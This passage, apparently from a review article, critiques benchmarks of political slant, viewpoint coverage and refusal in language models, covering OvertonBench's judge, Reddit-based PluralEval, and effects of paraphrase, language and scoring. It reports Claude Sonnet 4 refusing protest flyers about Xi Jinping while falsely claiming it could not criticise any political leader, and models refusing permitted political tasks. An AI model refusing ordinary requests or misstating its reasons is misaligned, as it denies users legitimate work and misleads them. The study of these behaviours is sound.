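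An answer that takes no position can seem neutral to both parties while representing nobody's view, and one that describes six positions can seem slanted if four of them are on the left. OvertonBench reused answers from the slant study, so Poole-Dayan and colleagues could compare models' slant with their coverage of viewpoints. o4-mini was the second most slanted model on the full slant leaderboard, yet it had the highest OvertonScore on the political questions. Across the seven models with both scores, the correlation between neutrality and coverage was −0.41, which the researchers describe as a potential trade-off.

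Seven models are too few to establish a trade-off between neutrality and viewpoint coverage. If there were no relationship, a correlation at least this strong would appear about 36% of the time (p ≈ 0.36), and the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.89 to 0.50. The data are compatible with a strong trade-off, no relationship, or more neutral models covering moderately more viewpoints.

Even a real correlation could have another cause. Strict carbon rules and stricter gun laws were the most common views on their questions, and both are associated with Democrats. An answer that leans towards the Democratic position could score higher by satisfying people who hold these views, without containing more viewpoints than a neutral answer.

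Changing one model's answers would be a better test than comparing seven models. Westwood and colleagues have already done this by telling models to take a neutral stance. According to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *New data on the political slant of AI models* (2025), the models then expressed more ambivalence, users saw the answers as more neutral, and Republicans became slightly more interested in using the models. If OvertonBench participants rated the ordinary and neutral versions of the same model's answers, any fall in coverage would be much stronger evidence of a trade-off between neutrality and coverage. The ratings would also show whether "ambivalence" means presenting more views or just committing to fewer.

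### The automated judge

Surveying 1,208 people for every new model is expensive, so Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested whether a judge model could predict the ratings. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a participant's written opinion on a question and the participant's ratings of seven models' answers, then asked it to predict the participant's rating of an eighth model's answer. They tested this only on the political questions.

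The judge's predictions were off by an average of 0.66 points on the five-point scale, compared with 0.70 for averaging the person's other seven ratings and rounding the result. The rank correlation with the real ratings was 0.66 for the judge and 0.64 for the simple average. The judge's accuracy therefore seems to come mostly from the person's ratings of other answers. This means it can estimate how existing participants would rate a new model, but a new question would still need new people to write opinions, vote and rate answers.

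The main evidence for the automated benchmark is a rank correlation of 0.88 between human scores and the judge's scores. To calculate it, the researchers replaced the human ratings of one model with predictions, recalculated all eight scores, and compared the new ranking with the original. They repeated this for each model and averaged the eight correlations.

This method almost guarantees a high figure, because seven of the eight models keep their human ratings every time. If the replaced model moves *k* places and the rest keep their order, the rank correlation is

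ρ = 1 − *k*(*k* + 1)/84

so even a move of three places gives 0.86. Applying the method to the published scores gives an average of about 0.89, close to the reported figure. But replacing each model's score with the average human score of the other seven, which uses no information about that model at all, gives about 0.91. A correlation of 0.88 is therefore not evidence that the judge can rank models.

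A more informative test is to rank all eight models by the judge's predictions and compare this ranking with the human one. The table gives the scores for the political questions, along with the judge's scores for three models new in 2025 that no participant rated.

| Model | Human ratings | Judge's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | – | 0.348 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.226 | 0.329 |
| GPT-5.1 | – | 0.327 |
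| o4-mini | 0.358 | 0.299 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.282 | 0.292 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.309 | 0.262 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.261 | 0.254 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.289 | 0.226 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.219 | 0.224 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.268 | 0.197 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | – | 0.188 |

For the eight models with both human and judge scores, the rank correlation between the two is only 0.26. The main reason is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which ranks seventh by human ratings and first by the judge's. Without it, the correlation rises to 0.68. Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that the judge overrates Claude's coverage but don't explain why. Perhaps Claude's answers mention many viewpoints, which raises the judge's scores, but don't make the people who hold those viewpoints feel well represented.

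A correlation of 0.68 would be useful for choosing among models, but a developer can't know in advance which model the judge will score inaccurately. The researchers propose using the judge as a first filter and running a human study on its top four to six candidates. In their data, the judge's top four included three of the real top four, compared with an average of two for a random choice. Its top six included five of the real top six, compared with an average of 4.5 for a random choice, so at that setting the filter discards few good models mainly because it discards few models overall.

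The differences between many of the models' human scores are smaller than the measurement error, so even a perfect judge might not rank the models in exactly the same order.

The researchers report fairly high coverage for two of the three newer models, Grok-4 and GPT-5.1, and the lowest coverage of any model for the third, Gemini 3 Pro. They also report that o4-mini remains the most pluralistic, but this doesn't follow from the predictions. In the table behind that claim, each of the eight older models' scores is exactly 0.004 above its human score, so the table apparently compares human ratings of the old models with predictions for the new ones. When the judge scores all the models, Grok-4 and GPT-5.1 rank above o4-mini. Gemini 3 Pro is last either way, so the judge at least doesn't seem to be biased towards its own model family. But given the error on Claude, the rankings of the three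 newer models aren't reliable without human ratings.

### Viewpoints from online debates

Another way to avoid the cost of a survey is to use opinions people have already published. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (Mundada, Surana and colleagues, 2026) introduces WildSCOPE, a dataset built from about 1,200 Reddit threads. The threads come from forums on economics and politics and from one where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The paper's method, PluralEval, splits the comments into single opinions, groups similar ones, and summarises each group as a viewpoint.

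The researchers then ask a model to list opinions people might hold about the question, and a judge model checks which match the viewpoints from Reddit. *Recall* is the share of Reddit viewpoints that appear in the model's list, which is a form of set coverage. *Precision* is the share of the model's opinions that match a Reddit viewpoint. OvertonBench has no equivalent of precision, so it doesn't penalise an answer for including views that nobody in the sample holds, although the formal definition of Overton pluralism rules them out.

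PluralEval therefore measures what a model can list on request, not what it offers unprompted. The main finding is that models cover fewer viewpoints when the prompt reveals what the user believes, and that they tend to leave out opposing views. The six models that Törnberg and Schimmel tested moved their own answers towards the asker's apparent politics. The Reddit results suggest that a stated belief also affects what a model reports about other people's opinions. In one check, GPT-4.1 had to pick the more popular of two opinions from the personal-disputes forum. It was right 77.4% of the time without a stated belief and 71.2% with one.

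The weakest part of PluralEval is how its judge matches opinions. In replies to reviewers, Mundada and colleagues report that the judge agreed with human raters on 80% of 100 pairs, and that most of its errors came from matching subtly different opinions on the same subject. They argue that this leniency doesn't affect comparisons between models because the judge is lenient with all of them. That holds only if it is equally lenient with each model, and a model that writes vague opinions could benefit more than one that writes precisely.

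PluralEval also hasn't tested whether people perceive higher-scoring answers as more pluralistic. The paper notes that a rater would need to know every viewpoint in the crowd to judge this. OvertonBench avoids this problem by asking people only whether an answer represents their own view. Its participants also match the US population on several characteristics, while Reddit users are disproportionately male. However, PluralEval can add new questions much more cheaply because collecting a thread doesn't require paying anyone.

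*PERSPECTRA* (Nie, Omoomi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can recognise different viewpoints in a text, which is a different skill from including them in an answer. The researchers took 762 arguments on 100 topics from Kialo, a debate website that lists points for and against a claim. GPT-4o rewrote each argument in five ways, using Reddit comments as a guide to style, producing 3,810 passages of about 100 words each. The researchers combined these passages into test items and gave them to 12 models, the newest of which are now well over a year old.

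| Task | Best model | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Count the distinct opinions in a text | 36.2% (QwQ-32B) | 44.0% |
| Match a passage to the original argument | 85.4% (DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B) | 90.6% |
| Decide which side a mixed text favours | 76.4% (GPT-4o) | 85.6% |

When models miscounted, they usually found too many opinions. On the 47 texts that all 12 models miscounted, 71.5% of the answers were too high, apparently because the models treated rewordings as new opinions. An automated method that uses a model to separate viewpoints could make the same mistake, which would enlarge the reference set and lower every model's coverage.

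Nie and colleagues conclude that humans clearly outperform every model on all three tasks. The percentages in the table support this, but GPT-4o-mini had a smaller average error than humans when counting opinions (0.94 opinions versus 1.01).

The low human score on counting viewpoints is a problem for set coverage in general, because coverage is the share of all viewpoints that an answer includes. PERSPECTRA treats "trophy hunting helps conservation" and "trophy hunting benefits local communities" as separate opinions, although both support the same side. OvertonBench would probably put people who make either argument in one group if they vote alike. An answer that gave only the conservation argument could therefore cover that side fully in OvertonBench but only half of it in PERSPECTRA.

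## Tests of how wording, language and answer format change the result

Every range reported so far depends on the wording of the prompts used to measure it. If a tester replaces "What is your opinion on this proposition?" with "What is your view on it?" and the model switches from agreeing to disagreeing, the new answer could be part of the model's range or measurement error.

The definition of a range doesn't settle whether to count a position that the model takes under only one of two wordings, because the tester chooses the prompts and could include both. For most purposes, a position should count only if the model takes it in response to something the prompt asks for or implies. A user can ask for the case for a flat tax, but can't expect to get it by swapping one synonym for another.

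As a rule of thumb, a tester can divide the average distance between a model's positions under two different personas by the average distance under two paraphrases of the same persona. A ratio near 1 means that a new persona changes the answers no more than a paraphrase does, so the apparent range is mostly noise. If the distances are 12 units and 2 units, the ratio is 6, and the personas account for most of the change in the answers.

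Noise distorts a range more than an average, because random shifts tend to cancel in an average, while width and area depend on the most extreme scores. Suppose a model has a single position on an axis, and rewording shifts its score by random, normally distributed amounts with a standard deviation of 1 point. Ten wordings will then span about 3.1 points on average, and a hundred will span about 5.0.

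### Forced choices and paraphrases in 2024

Röttger and colleagues made this problem widely known. They found 12 earlier studies that had given language models the Political Compass Test. Ten of these forced the model to pick one of the test's four options, and none had conclusively shown that its results would hold if the wording changed.

They then tested ten models at temperature 0. When the prompt did not tell the models to choose, the one that picked an option most often did so for only 76% of the propositions, and five never or almost never did. The researchers read 100 of the answers in which a model picked no option. In 95 of them the model said it could not express an opinion, and in 63 it argued both sides. Only six were refusals. Forcing a choice therefore mostly removes balanced answers, which are the ones that matter for Overton pluralism.

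The paraphrase test used ten wordings of the opening question and the two models that complied most often. Between the wordings that gave the most distant results, GPT-3.5 moved from (−1.5, −1.9) to (−3.2, −4.4) and Mistral 7B from (−3.6, −5.2) to (−6.0, −3.5). Each moved about 3 units, which is more than the distance between the test website's 2020 placements of Joe Biden and Donald Trump. GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers on 23 of the 62 propositions and Mistral 7B on 14.

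In the experiment by Weber and colleagues, GPT-3.5's positions under different ideological roles were up to 13.7 units apart, about 4.5 times the 3-unit spread across the ten paraphrases. The ratio is rough because the prompts, and possibly the model versions, differed. It still suggests that most of the movement between roles was due to the roles themselves, even though the model was very sensitive to wording.

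Röttger and colleagues also asked both models for free text, such as a blog post taking a clear stance. On 19 propositions, GPT-3.5 usually agreed in multiple choice but usually disagreed in free text, and Mistral did the same on 23. No proposition changed from disagreement to agreement. A shift in one direction across so many subjects looks more like a tendency to agree with multiple-choice statements, or to disagree in free text, than a wide range of political positions.

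### Stable totals and unstable answers

Two years later, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) reached almost the opposite conclusion about paraphrases in a larger test, *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*. They gave 26 models the Political Compass Test, SapplyValues (46 items) and 8Values (70 items), ten times each, at temperature 0.7. To test wording, they gave seven of the models ten equivalent introductions adapted from Röttger and colleagues, and left the items unchanged.

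Model identity accounted for 90.1–98.1% of the variance on the five axes with reported results, and the choice of introduction accounted for only 0.4–1.7%. The range for introductions understates the effect of wording because it counts only shifts that the models share. An introduction that moves one model left and another right adds almost nothing to it.

Wording can account for at most the variance that model identity doesn't explain. On the Political Compass Test, that is 3.1% of the variance on the economic axis and 5.2% on the social axis. Even if wording accounted for all of it, the standard deviation of one model's social scores would be less than a quarter of the standard deviation between models. The newer models may be steadier than the two that Röttger and colleagues tested, but variance shares alone can't establish this, because they also depend on how much the seven models differ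 from each other.

A total can also stay stable while answers to individual questions change. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 24 mostly international issues, such as who owns Crimea. It used five techniques: a plain question, a question with an opposing argument, one with arguments for both sides, a reversed question, and a question in a local language. Each had three paraphrases, for a total of 3,117 responses.

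A model's stance stayed the same in 118 of the 216 combinations of model and issue. Grok-3-mini changed on 5 issues and Mistral-7B on 19. Paraphrasing alone caused some of these changes. In the published results for plain questions, at least one of the three paraphrases produced the opposite stance in 42 combinations. Five issues account for 26 of those 42, and eight of the nine models switched stance on the Kashmir dispute.

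These counts probably overstate the effect of wording. The temperature was 0.9 and each paraphrase ran only once, so some of the changes could be random. Some of the reversed questions also weren't real opposites. One pair asked whether Palestinians are entitled to their land and whether Israelis are entitled to theirs. Answering "yes" to both counted as a change of side, although many people would say yes to both.

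Still, a model's total score can stay stable when its individual answers change, because independent shifts mostly cancel when the score combines 62 answers. A range estimated for one issue therefore needs its own paraphrase test, even if the model's overall position on the map is steady.

### Why model identity explains over 90% of the variance or under 3%

Sakhawat and colleagues varied the wording and kept the persona fixed. Bućan and colleagues did the reverse and attributed under 3% of the variance to model identity. The invented scores below, on an axis from 0 (far right) to 100 (far left), show how the same two models can produce both results.

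| Prompt | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| No persona, first wording | 60 | 70 |
| No persona, second wording | 62 | 72 |
| Left-wing persona, first wording | 90 | 100 |
| Right-wing persona, first wording | 10 | 20 |

Model B scores 10 points higher than model A in every row. An audit that varied only the wording would use the first two rows. The four scores in those rows average 66, and their squared distances from that average add up to 104. The gap between the models accounts for 100 of that 104, or 96%, and the wording accounts for the remaining 4.

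An audit that varied only the persona would use the last two rows, where the squared distances add up to 6,500. The gap between the models again accounts for 100, now only 1.5% of the total, and the persona accounts for the other 6,400.

The share attributed to model identity therefore depends on what else the tester varied, and it can fall from 96% to 1.5% even when the models stay the same. Movement in points is easier to interpret. In the example, rewording the question moves each model's answer by 2 points, while changing the persona moves it by 80.

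Calculating this ratio for real models requires several personas and several paraphrases of each. Bućan and colleagues left paraphrases to future work. Their nearest substitute was the non-political persona, which moved DeepSeek about a tenth as far as the extreme political personas did. Debevc and colleagues used short labels and longer descriptions for each persona, but these aren't paraphrases either, because a description adds information about what the persona believes.

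### Contested terms and loaded premises

Some rewordings carry a political message. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues wrote questions with a built-in assumption and also pairs of questions that differed only in contested terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". The ten models answered every prompt five times as multiple choice and five times as free text.

The contested terms shifted the models' stance by an average of 0.74 points on a five-point scale, and the loaded assumptions shifted it by 1.14. The best evidence that these shifts aren't noise is that every model, in both formats, moved towards the side that favours the term. Random sensitivity to wording would move answers in both directions.

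Changing the terms reversed the side a model supported in 16.9% of pairs for the seven open-weight models and an average of 4.2% for the three closed ones. The closed models differed widely in multiple choice, where GPT-6 Luna reversed on 20.9% of pairs, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite reversed on at most 0.9%.

Contested terms had more effect in multiple choice for nine of the ten models, although the researchers had predicted larger effects in free text. Loaded assumptions did have more effect in free text for eight models. For the open-weight models, a model's answers in the two formats fell on the same side of an issue in only 70.6% of matched cases.

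Some of this movement is not a change of opinion. "Illegal immigrants" describes people differently from "undocumented migrants", so the two questions don't mean exactly the same thing. In the multiple-choice format, the loaded assumptions were separate statements. A person could agree both that immigration strains public services and that it helps the economy, but the scoring would count those two answers as a shift, as Macmillan-Scott and colleagues acknowledge.

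A tester who wants to know which views users can get on purpose should report shifts caused by wording separately from the range of answers. Someone who writes "illegal immigrants" may want a neutral answer and not know that the term is affecting it.

### Evidence from different languages

Alali and colleagues tried five techniques, and changing the language of the prompt altered the models' stances most. In disputes between countries with different languages, the models tended to support the side whose language the prompt used.

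Language also affects answers on topics other than territorial disputes. Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026), in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, gave five models the official English, Spanish and French versions of the Political Compass Test, four times each at temperature 0.5. All five stayed on the economic left in every language. GPT-3.5 moved the most, from −5.7 in English to −0.9 in French on the economic axis and from −3.9 to 0.3 on the social axis.

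Comparisons between models were less stable. Depending on the axis, four or five of the ten pairs of models changed order when the language changed from English to Spanish or French. Some of these reversals mean little because the models' scores were already close. For example, GPT-4o and Mistral Large were only 0.06 points apart on the social axis in English.

A translated questionnaire differs from the original in wording as well as language. The researchers therefore repeated the test with independent machine translations of the English text. They also paraphrased all three versions by translating them into German and back. The table shows how far each model's economic score in Spanish was from its score in English. Positive numbers mean the Spanish score was further right.

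| Model | Official versions | Independent translation | Paraphrased versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o | −0.1 | −0.6 | −1.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | −0.1 | 0.3 | −1.0 |
| Qwen-2.5 | 0.0 | 0.6 | −1.5 |
| Mistral Large | −1.7 | −1.2 | −1.6 |

Only Mistral Large moved in the same direction by a similar amount with both the official versions and the paraphrases. Spanish seems to make GPT-3.5 more right-wing and to have almost no effect on GPT-4o in the official versions, but with the paraphrases GPT-3.5 doesn't move and GPT-4o moves clearly left. Part of the reason is that paraphrasing the English questionnaire moved four models' economic scores 0.9 to 2.5 points to the right, which by itself makes their Spanish scores look further left. Rewording within one language can therefore move a model as far as switching languages.

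Some of the French results are much more consistent. On the social axis, GPT-3.5 scored 3.5 to 4.2 points more authoritarian in French than in English with all three sets of questionnaires, while GPT-4o scored 2.0 to 2.4 points more libertarian. One bad translation is unlikely to explain these shifts.

Language can matter more than a persona. Levy Yeyati and colleagues describe an earlier study by Helwe and colleagues that varied both the language of the prompt and the nationality assigned to the model. Changing the language spread the models' positions about two and a half times as far as changing the nationality. Those questionnaires were machine-translated too, which could explain some of the difference.

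*Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* (Weeber, Ceron and Padó, 2026) found very little difference between languages in the political opinions models expressed. The study used 239 statements from European voting advice websites, in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian, and sampled 30 answers to each prompt. The models' overall political stance didn't differ significantly between English and any other language. The main exception was environmental protection, which the models supported more in German, Spanish and Italian than in English.

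They also trained two small models on statements from English-language party manifestos, rewarding left-wing answers in one version and right-wing answers in another. The models' opinions shifted by similar amounts in all five languages. This is good evidence that training in one language can change a model's political opinions in others, at least among related European languages.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Weeber and colleagues kept only the six of 15 models that passed at least half of a set of robustness tests, which excluded the models most likely to vary. They also averaged over many wordings, which reduces differences that come from a single translation. Pooling models can also hide shifts. The five Spanish shifts with the official questionnaires average only 0.05 points, because GPT-3.5 and Mistral Large moved in opposite directions. But Weeber and colleagues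 also tested each model separately and found few differences, so pooling can't explain all of the disagreement.

### When the questionnaire changes the conclusion

Switching to a different set of questions can have a larger effect than rewording or translating them. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, compared models' answers to two sets of Swiss political questions. The first was the Smartvote questionnaire, which 66 models and 184 members of the Swiss parliament had completed. The second was 48 national referendums held between 2021 and 2026. Nine models read an official summary of each proposal and voted yes or no, and the main analysis includes eight of these models. The temperature was 0 throughout.

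For each model, Barmettler correlated a party's place on the left-right scale with how often the model agreed with it. On the questionnaire, the correlation averaged −0.77 across the eight models, so agreement fell steadily from left to right. On the referendums it averaged +0.34, and most models agreed most with the centrist and centre-right parties. The correlation was higher on the referendums for all eight models. An auditor would classify the models as left-wing from the questionnaire but most of them as centrist from the referendums.

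Barmettler suggests that models endorse progressive principles but reject specific policies once the trade-offs are clear. The evidence for this explanation is mixed. Grok 4.20 voted no on 94% of the proposals and Mistral Large on 83%. Both rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates, which looks like a general resistance to change. The other six models showed no significant tendency either way. Smartvote's questions also aren't especially abstract. One is whether Switzerland should have a minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month.

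Models may also have memorized the referendum results. GPT-5.4 chose the winning side in 97.9% of the referendums. Barmettler argues that memorization can't explain the shift to the centre, because a memorized result doesn't determine which party a model agrees with. But if centrist parties back the winning side more often than other parties do, a model that repeats memorized results will agree with them most. Models chose the winning side about as often in referendums held after their release, which is evidence against memorization, but even the two models with the most such referendums had only eight each.

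Two questionnaires meant to measure the same thing can give different results. In the 26-model audit, economic scores from the three questionnaires correlated at 0.91–0.92, but the social axis of the Political Compass Test had almost no correlation (0.03) with the authority scale of SapplyValues. Sakhawat and colleagues conclude that the test's social axis measures cultural progressivism instead of attitudes to authority.

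SapplyValues could instead be the outlier, because the paper's own results show that the same social axis correlates at 0.74 with the authority scale of 8Values, while the two dedicated authority scales correlate with each other at −0.19. Either way, ranges from different questionnaires are easier to compare on the economic axis than on the social one.

### What to report with an estimate of a range

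To make an estimate comparable with others, a tester has to publish the full text of every prompt, including each persona and its paraphrases, and report how much the paraphrases alone changed the model's answers. For each language, the tester should say who or what translated the questions. The tester should also give the exact model version and the date of the test, because developers can change a model without changing its name.

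Testers should report the order of the questions if the model sees its earlier answers. Tosato, Helbling and colleagues, in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, gave personality questionnaires to 25 open models in 250 orders, with earlier questions and answers left in the conversation. Even for models with over 400 billion parameters, answers to the same question had a standard deviation above 0.3 on a five-point scale. Letting a model reason before answering increased the variation in most cases, so testers should also state whether reasoning was on.

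Studies need to report the number of repeats together with the temperature. Repeating an identical prompt at temperature 0 reveals almost nothing about random variation, while at 0.9 one run per prompt isn't enough to separate that variation from the effect of the prompt. The range of noisy results also grows with the number of runs, so a range taken over a hundred runs can't be compared directly with one taken over ten. Averaging the repeats of each prompt before measuring the range removes much of this problem.

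Readers also need to know which answers the model could give, whether the prompt told it to pick a side, and how the scoring treated neutral answers and refusals. For free text, the choice of judge can change the result. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues scored the same free-text answers from open-weight models with three different judges and found that contested terms reversed the model's stance in 7.8% to 20.5% of pairs, depending on the judge. In a sample of 200 answers, the judges' median rating fell on the same side as the human consensus for 80.5% of answers. Publishing the answers as well as the scores would let other researchers check how much of a range depends on the judge.

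## Refusals and the reasons a position is missing

A small range, such as the one Azzopardi and Moshfeghi measured for DeepSeek-V2, can have several causes. The model may refuse some requests or hedge by giving both sides when the user asked for one. It may lack the ability to argue a view. A filter outside the model, usually a separate program that checks requests and answers, may also block the text before the user sees it.

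Suppose a user asks for an essay in favour of giving a hereditary king real political power. The table shows what each cause would look like and what further observation would support it.

| Cause | What the user gets | Evidence for this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | A statement that the model won't write the essay | The model writes the same kind of essay for the opposite side, or for this side after a change in its instructions |
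| Hedging | An essay that covers both sides | A one-sided essay appears once the prompt rules out a balanced one |
| Missing ability | An essay that monarchists wouldn't recognise as their view | The model also fails at related tasks, such as picking the better of two monarchist arguments |
| Outside filter | An error message, or an answer from another model | The essay appears when the tester runs the same model without the filter |

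The neutral answers that nearly disappeared under Bućan and colleagues' extreme prompts fit the pattern for hedging.

A model's refusal often includes a reason, but the reason can be wrong. For *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), the Oversight Board, which reviews content decisions on Meta's platforms, asked ten models for protest flyers about various leaders. Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a flyer about Xi Jinping, and one refusal included the claim that the model couldn't criticise Xi "or any other political leader". But it wrote all five flyers about Donald Trump and all five about King Charles III.

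So the model can write protest flyers, and it doesn't follow the general rule it cited. Anthropic has trained Claude on a written trait that excludes rhetoric for "political ads or propaganda", but this trait can't explain the difference either, because it would apply equally to a flyer about Trump.

### How the scoring of refusals changes a range

A hypothetical model answers ten questions under each of two personas, on a scale from −10 (far left) to 10 (far right). Its default position is −2. It answers all ten at −8 as a left-winger, but as a right-winger it answers four at 8 and refuses the other six.

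| Treatment of refusals | Right-wing position | Width, including the default |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral: each refusal scores 0 | 3.2 | 11.2 |
| Missing: the average leaves refusals out | 8 | 16 |
| Failure: a persona counts only if the model answers at least half the questions | none | 6 |

The neutral score is the hardest to defend, because it assigns the model a mildly right-wing position it never expressed. Leaving refusals out makes sense when the goal is to find out which positions a model will express at all, as long as the tester publishes the refusal rate alongside the width. The failure rule suits someone who needs a model to play a role reliably.

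In Barmettler's referendum experiment, Mistral Large read summaries of 48 Swiss proposals in Romansh, a language with about 60,000 regular speakers. It refused to vote on 42% of them and voted "yes" on 23 of the remaining 28 (82%). If refusals count as "no", the share of "yes" votes falls to 48%. If each refusal counts as half a "yes", the share is 69%. In German, the model voted "yes" only 17% of the time. It therefore voted "yes" more often in Romansh under all three scoring rules, but the difference ranges from 31 to 65 percentage points depending on the rule.

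Barmettler replaced unreadable answers to the Smartvote questionnaire with the neutral midpoint, but excluded four models that refused more than a quarter of the questions. One of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro, refused 83.6%, so the midpoint rule would have made it look like a committed centrist. Excluding these models avoids that mistake, but also removes some of the models for which refusals matter most.

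Some scoring rules group refusals with hedging. *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) put eight models through political role-play scenarios and used judge models to rate how firmly each response took a stance. The lowest score, 0 out of 5, covers both "refusal" and "no stance". The average rose from 3.08 for direct questions to 4.47 during the role-play, but the score can't show how much of that rise came from fewer refusals, fewer balanced answers or firmer opinions.

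The Oversight Board also asked for yes-or-no opinions about governments, and counted answers as refusals if they gave both sides without choosing one. By this rule, the models refused 41% of the requests. The rule is reasonable for checking whether a model follows instructions, but some of the answers it counts as refusals could score well on a test of Overton pluralism.

### The developers' own evaluations

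OpenAI's evaluation from October 2025 uses about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions, from emotionally charged liberal wording through neutral to emotionally charged conservative wording. GPT-5 thinking grades the answers from 0 to 1, where higher scores mean more bias, on five axes:

- *user invalidation*, which means dismissing the user's viewpoint
- *user escalation*, which means amplifying the user's political slant
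- *personal political expression*, which means presenting opinions as the model's own
- *asymmetric coverage*, which means giving one side where several legitimate views exist
- *political refusals*, which means declining a political question without a valid reason under OpenAI's Model Spec

The worst bias scores for the older models were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than the older ones. The reference answers that OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity also scored above zero. Bias mostly took the form of personal opinions, asymmetric coverage and escalation, while refusals were rare. Charged liberal questions increased bias more than charged conservative ones.

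The refusal score measures compliance with OpenAI's policy rather than the range of views a model will express. A refusal that the Model Spec permits doesn't count, no matter how many people hold the missing view. The published examples are all questions, such as why the government doesn't use the military at the border. A model could answer them all well and still refuse to write an essay for one side.

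OpenAI also estimates that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias, and it attributes this partly to most conversations having nothing to do with politics. If one response in a thousand were political, an overall rate of 0.01% would mean that 10% of the political responses were biased.

Anthropic's November 2025 evaluation is better suited to finding missing positions because it pairs requests from opposing political perspectives. It contains 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, and the tasks include persuasive essays, stories and jokes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the responses.

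The main score is *even-handedness*, which measures whether a model responds to both sides with similar depth, engagement and evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 Maverick 66%. Llama also had the highest refusal rate, at 9%, compared with 5% for Opus, 3% for Sonnet and almost none for Grok. These rates combine both sides, so Opus could have refused 5% of the requests from each side, or 10% from one side and none from the other.

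A third score is the share of responses that acknowledge opposing views. It was 46% for Opus, 35% for Sonnet (28% before a correction), 34% for Grok and 31% for Llama. Anthropic treats a high share as a good sign. But for a user who asked for a persuasive essay, a paragraph of counterarguments may be unwanted hedging. Adding counterarguments could raise a model's score here and also make its positions look more moderate on the political map.

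The comparison between companies is somewhat uneven because the Claude models ran with a system prompt that told them to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without one. Anthropic acknowledges that system prompts can appreciably change the results, so the gap of five or six points between GPT-5 and the Claude models is weak evidence of a difference in training. The test also covers only single requests, mostly about US politics.

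The choice of grader seems to matter less. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on even-handedness for 92% of the pairs in a subsample, compared with 85% agreement among human graders in a similar test. In its *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, Anthropic suggests that Claude put more weight on whether the two responses matched in substance and presentation. The two graders' overall scores for the models correlated at 0.86, but with so few models, one outlier such as Llama could produce much of that correlation.

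### Refusals that may come from missing ability

*When Models Refuse* (Kabir, 2025) argues that some refusals come from a lack of ability rather than from a safety rule, the usual explanation. The study compares two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, on 126 political questions, each with two possible answers. The prompts asked each model to answer as itself, as a liberal or as a conservative, and included liberal arguments, conservative arguments or none. Gemma played both personas with few refusals, but Llama often refused to answer as a conservative, especially on contentious social topics.

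Kabir then altered the models' *activations*, the numbers a model computes as it processes text, to push the models towards conservative answers. Gemma gave more conservative answers, while Llama mostly gave more refusals.

To find out why, Kabir used *sparse autoencoders*, tools that split a model's activations into many features, some of which correspond to recognisable subjects. On average, a political statement activated 7.3 times as many features in Gemma as in Llama. A judge model could often identify a statement's topic from descriptions of Gemma's features but rarely from descriptions of Llama's. Kabir calls the combination of rich political features and the ability to follow political instructions *ideological depth*.

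In the most important experiment, switching off 71 of Gemma's political features sharply raised its refusal rate on most topics, from close to zero. This is fairly good evidence that a model can refuse because it lacks something it needs to answer.

The experiment changed Gemma, so it is much weaker evidence about why Llama refuses. Llama could produce similar refusals for a different reason. Bernardelle and colleagues ran an experiment in which Llama 3.1 8B couldn't refuse, and a right-authoritarian label moved the model clearly towards that corner. The model apparently had enough information to choose many right-wing answers, which suggests that training, rather than a lack of ability, accounts for at least some of its refusals.

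The abstract describes the figure of 7.3 as a ratio of political features, but the count includes every feature that a political statement activated. Kabir selected 71 features in Gemma and 16 in Llama for their link to political answers, a ratio of about 4.4. These counts depend partly on the autoencoders. Both autoencoders have the same number of features and were trained on similar kinds of text, but Llama's came from a version of the model without instruction training.

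A useful check would be to switch off 71 equally active features in Gemma that have nothing to do with politics. If refusals rose just as much, general damage to the model would explain the result. The altered model sometimes failed to follow instructions, and those failures were scored in the same category as refusals. Kabir accepts that general damage may explain some of the failures and that the findings may not extend to larger models.

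A researcher could also test Llama directly by showing it strong and weak conservative arguments on the topics where it refuses and asking which are stronger. If it chose correctly, lack of knowledge would be an unlikely explanation for the refusals.

### Refusals by language and country

Early chatbots' refusal rates differed greatly between languages. Barmettler cites a study by Urman and Makhortykh in which Google's Bard, later renamed Gemini, refused 90% of Russian queries about Vladimir Putin but 19% of English ones. Barmettler also cites Haman and Školník, who reported that Gemini refused 79% of queries during the 2024 European elections. Google has since replaced the models tested in both studies.

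Refusal rates still vary widely in newer models. In Barmettler's referendum experiment, Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 98% of the votes after reading a brief German summary, 54% after a brief Romansh one, and 13% after reading the full text, which included arguments for and against. Since it voted on most proposals when it had more information, its refusals after the summaries don't reflect an inability to vote. Grok 4.20 instead refused more often with the longer texts in German (22–27% of the votes) and French (50–73%), and refused under 9% in the other conditions.

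Some of these refusals may not be real. The software searched each response for a "yes" or "no" and counted ambiguous or multi-paragraph responses as refusals. If Grok tended to explain its vote after reading a longer text, the software could have recorded a clear vote as a refusal.

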